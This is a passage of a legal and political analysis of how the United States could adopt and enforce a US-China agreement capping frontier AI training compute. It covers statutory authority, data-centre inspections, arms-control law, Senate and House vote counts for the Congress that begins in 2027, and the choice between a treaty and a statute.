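Sharing the register with China would raise another problem, because the act protects confidential business information unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. A president could argue that the agreement served national defence and that China would not carry out its side without the data. That argument is reasonable, but companies would contest it, and Congress could settle the question with a one-sentence provision.

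The act's second power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Government lawyers might argue that this includes directing computing time away from large training runs. That would stretch the act, which exists mainly to get the military the goods it needs. The act also limits the president's control over ordinary civilian markets to materials that are scarce and essential to defence. After the Supreme Court's tariff decision in February 2026, a president would take a considerable risk by relying on a general law for a ban that could reshape a major industry.

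Even where the act clearly applies, it is a weak basis for a permanent agreement. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The maximum punishment for refusing to provide information is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions during an emergency caused at least partly by a foreign threat, but only transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The act might cover a Chinese company renting American chips, or a foreign fund investing in a data centre. It does not easily cover an American company using its own chips to train its own model.

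A president probably could not seize or close the data centres without a statute either. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute allowed it. Justice Jackson wrote his opinion on presidential power in that case. A president who had made an agreement with China would have a better argument than Truman had, but it would probably still fail. Congress regulates commerce, and presidents have no long history of making agreements that restrict private research and investment at home.

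If a model posed an immediate danger, judges might well let the government act first and look for legal authority afterwards. Other governments could not count on such leniency for an agreement meant to last for years.

### What the new statute would have to contain

The central provision would ban training above the limit and set the penalties. Congress could not safely copy the draft's definitions. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. Under their draft, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above the limits "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. An American prosecutor could not rely on that assumption, because the government has to prove each element of a crime. Congress could avoid the problem by making it an offence to knowingly exceed the computation limit, whatever the developer intended. A clear number would also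 help avoid a dispute over broad definitions like the one in *Bond*.

**Changes to the limit.** The draft lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately for up to 30 days in urgent cases. After that, the change needs approval from an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council can also amend the agreement itself by consensus, so an American official could accept new duties for the country without a vote in Congress. American courts might not enforce such changes. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not law that courts could apply. Congress could let the Commerce Department adopt small changes by regulation and require a new congressional vote for large ones.

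The draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before anyone starts a training run of more than 10²² operations. A cluster of 16 H100s could reach that level in about a week. A Chinese official could therefore veto a fairly small project at an American university, and the draft gives the university no right to appeal to a court. Congress would probably insist that an American agency make the final decision on American projects. China would then want the same right over Chinese projects, which would weaken each country's check on the other.

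**Access to data centres.** In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace without the owner's consent. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Congress could authorize warrants for AI inspections, as it did for inspections of chemical plants. It would also have to make judges available at short notice, because the draft allows only 24 hours between the decision to inspect a suspected site and entry.

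The continuous checks at listed clusters, which could include cameras and resident inspectors, would need more than a warrant for a single visit. A licence might work better. Nuclear power plants already have resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and operators accept this as a condition of running a plant. Congress could require an AI licence for large clusters, with inspection as one of its terms. The licence would still have to limit what inspectors could examine, since a data centre may hold the private records of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with AI training.

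**Secrets and compensation.** Developers would have to show the technical body all their training code and data. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but an inspector could still learn a valuable method by reading the code. Chemical companies can sue the American government over leaks, and AI companies would surely ask for the same right. They might also claim that the government had taken their property. Scher and colleagues point out that the government may take private property for public use if it pays the owner. Large data centres would stay where they are, under private ownership, but the government might have to pay to move smaller clusters.

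**State laws.** The statute should override any state law that would prevent compliance, such as a privacy or trade secret law that barred a company from showing data to inspectors. It need not override every state AI law. A developer could, for example, comply with both the federal training limit and a state requirement to have a safety plan. Industry groups would probably ask Congress to override more state laws in return for their support. Agreeing could win some Republican votes, but it could also lose votes among members who want stricter state rules.

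Congress would have to pass all this before the agreement took effect, because the register is due 120 days after that date and Congress took far longer than that to pass the implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Genocide Convention is a good precedent for passing the law first. The Senate consented to it in 1986 on the understanding that the president would not ratify it until Congress had passed an implementing law. Congress did so in 1988, and the United States then ratified the convention.

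### Whether AI limits count as arms control

The 1961 arms control statute allows militarily significant limits on American forces or "armaments" only through a treaty or new legislation. It is unclear whether a limit on training AI is a limit on armaments, because the same model can write essays and plan an attack, and most of the companies that train the largest models sell mainly to civilians.

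The draft makes the statute more likely to apply. Its training limit covers governments as well as companies, and its register has no general exception for military clusters, although sensitive sites could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The armed forces would have to give up any model that needed more computation than the limit allowed. If such models were important for cyberattacks, intelligence or targeting, it would be hard to deny that the limit was militarily significant.

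Negotiators could avoid the question of whether the statute applies by exempting military systems, but each side could then do in a military data centre what the agreement banned everywhere else. They would do better to assume that the statute applies, which would change little in practice because the training limit needs new legislation anyway, and new legislation satisfies the statute. The statute would mainly prevent a president acting alone from accepting a binding limit on military AI.

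The Senate's declarations in favour of treaties are a bigger political obstacle. Many senators would insist on a treaty for AI too if they saw AI as a weapon.

### Votes in the Congress that begins in January 2027

Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two held by senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). By 4 December, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still undecided (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*).

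The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat is in favour.

| Step | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | House votes needed | House Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent to a treaty | 67 | 11 | None | None |
| Pass a statute that the president signs | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 4 | 218 | None |
| Pass a statute over a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 30 |

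(The last figure would fall slightly if Democrats won either of the undecided races.)

A treaty with a training limit would need both Senate consent and an implementing statute. An agreement approved by statute, as NAFTA was, would need only the statute. The treaty route therefore requires seven more Republican senators than the statutory route, and a second vote.

Past votes suggest how hard it would be to find enough Republican support. If Republicans backed an AI treaty at the same rate as New START, 14 or 15 of the 44 in the new Senate would vote yes, which would be enough. At the rate for the test ban, only three would, which is one too few even to end debate on a statute. About nine in ten Republicans have voted for arms agreements signed by Republican presidents, and at that rate a treaty would need fewer than half the Democrats.

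If Democrats ended the filibuster, they could pass a statute without Republican votes in the Senate. Mesa reports in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that Schumer kept his post as Senate Democratic leader in December against Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to abolish the 60-vote rule. Schumer has not committed either way since the November elections. Democrats can already pass some budget bills with 51 votes. They could probably use one to pay for inspectors or compensate chip owners, but not to ban training, because such bills must deal with spending and taxes.

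The House should be easier. A bill would pass even if every Republican and 42 Democrats voted against it, so a few Democrats close to the technology industry could not block it alone. They would have more power if the majority were narrow. Lee quotes the political scientist Michele Swers on how small groups can "wield a lot of influence" in that case.

In 2027 and 2028, whether a training limit is possible depends more on Donald Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, than on the exact size of the Democratic majority. If he opposed a limit, Congress could not make an agreement without him. It could try to pass a domestic limit over his veto, but that would take as many Republican senators as a treaty would, plus 30 House Republicans. If he supported an agreement, he could probably persuade far more than 11 Republican senators to vote for it.

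A new president in 2029 would also face a different Senate, because voters will fill about a third of the seats in November 2028. Supporters of an agreement cannot count on having 56 Democrats then.

Public opinion offers only a little help. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites polls that make public support for limits on AI development seem plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that most countries have little data. People who support slowing AI may not accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Even a clear majority might not sway senators, as the test ban showed. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

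### Ways to combine the routes

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to the agreement they propose. The two governments would start with joint declarations, then set up secure channels and notify each other before large training runs. They would test inspections before accepting firm limits. The early steps could be political commitments, so a president could start without the support of 60 senators. The later steps would need Congress, which would by then have some evidence about whether verification works.

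Congress could pass a statute limiting AI training at home to back a political commitment, in which the American and Chinese presidents made a non-binding promise to keep matching limits. Congress could delay the American limit until the president certified that China had an equivalent one and that the United States could check it. This would answer the complaint that American companies might stop while Chinese companies continued. Congress has long used conditions like this. The law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Field v. Clark*, for example, let the president impose tariffs on goods from countries that treated American products unfairly.

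This design would be the easiest binding limit to pass, and a later president could not repeal it alone. But that president could refuse to certify, or could stop enforcing the law. In 2025 Trump declined for months to enforce a statute against TikTok, even after the Supreme Court upheld it. Congress could make this harder by giving courts a role in enforcement, for example by letting competitors sue a company that broke the limit. China would still have no legal right to American compliance.

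Congress could set minimum terms for an AI agreement in advance and let the president conclude any agreement that met them, much as it does for civilian nuclear cooperation. It would need to specify how reliable the inspections must be and which secrets must stay protected. This would let negotiators move quickly. But members who distrusted the president would hesitate to grant this authority, and a Democratic Congress is unlikely to give Trump broad authority to negotiate with China. Congress would more readily grant advance authority over technical details, such as the list of chips in the register, after it had approved the main agreement.

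**A review law.** Under a law like the one for the 2015 Iran deal, a president would have to submit any AI agreement to Congress and wait before carrying it out. This would be useful if a president offered China looser chip controls in return for promises on safety, because the controls could not be loosened during the review. A review law could not replace a statute on AI training, because no president has a power over American AI developers equivalent to the power Obama had to waive sanctions on Iran. Trump would also have to sign a law covering his own agreements, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto.

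**Limits on withdrawal.** The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends four, because a developer in a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about that time, and members would want to be free to respond. Four months is short compared with other agreements; in a set of 86 that Finke cites, about 28 percent had a notice period of four months or less. A short period would make the agreement easier to accept but would give American courts very little time to hear a challenge to a president's withdrawal. Congress could compensate by copying the NATO statute's restriction on withdrawal, though no court has tested that restriction.

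The draft also requires any country that withdraws to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A president might be able to give notice of withdrawal without Congress, but would need a statute and a great deal of money to take the chips from their owners. The United States would probably break this promise if it ever withdrew, and senators would be right to question it before agreeing.

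An expiry date might be a better compromise. Finke suggests a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing more powerful AI. A temporary limit would be easier to defend in Congress, as the five-year SALT I agreement was. But companies might spend the last year preparing to resume large training runs. Senators would also want to approve the organisation's conditions, which would not yet exist when they voted on the original agreement.

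### Asking for a "treaty" or an "agreement"

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that each party "shall not develop" superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call their closely related draft an agreement and write that each party "does not develop" it. The difference in wording does not settle the legal form, because both drafts contain many firm duties and a document called an agreement can still be an Article II treaty under American law.

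The drafts differ more on who can order a challenge inspection. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a 15-member council that could order one by majority vote, so other countries could send inspectors to an American site over American objections. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the consent of every council member, including the United States. Senators who disliked having one vote among many in the Seabed Authority would find this much easier to accept. But requiring unanimous consent would also let China or the United States block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness in an agreement meant to catch cheating.

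The best argument for insisting on a treaty is that AI limits would be new, important and costly to private companies. The treaty power is also the safer legal basis for an arms limit. A treaty would need support from both parties, which should make the next president less likely to withdraw from it. Chinese officials saw Trump abandon the Iran deal, so they might ask for a Senate vote before accepting limits of their own. Senators who thought a president had bypassed them could refuse to pass the implementing law.

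However, a treaty would leave most of the domestic work undone. Congress would still have to pass the statute, which would do more than Senate consent to stop an American company from training a forbidden model. Insisting on a treaty would let 34 senators block an agreement that large majorities of both houses supported. It could also cause long delays, and the two governments would have to choose a training limit that would still make sense afterwards. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators revise such limits as often as every couple of months. A treaty also gives less protection against withdrawal than supporters often hope, as the climate convention shows.

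Campaigners who ask only for an "agreement" run a different risk, that a president could satisfy them with another promise to talk, like the one Trump and Xi made in September. Demanding a treaty would rule that out. Campaigners could also rule it out by asking for a binding training limit, inspections that both sides trust and an American statute to enforce them, without specifying how the United States should approve the agreement.

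If 60 to 66 senators support the agreement, a statute that both approves and implements it seems the better route. With 67 or more, a president could reasonably seek a treaty, provided Congress passed the implementing statute first.
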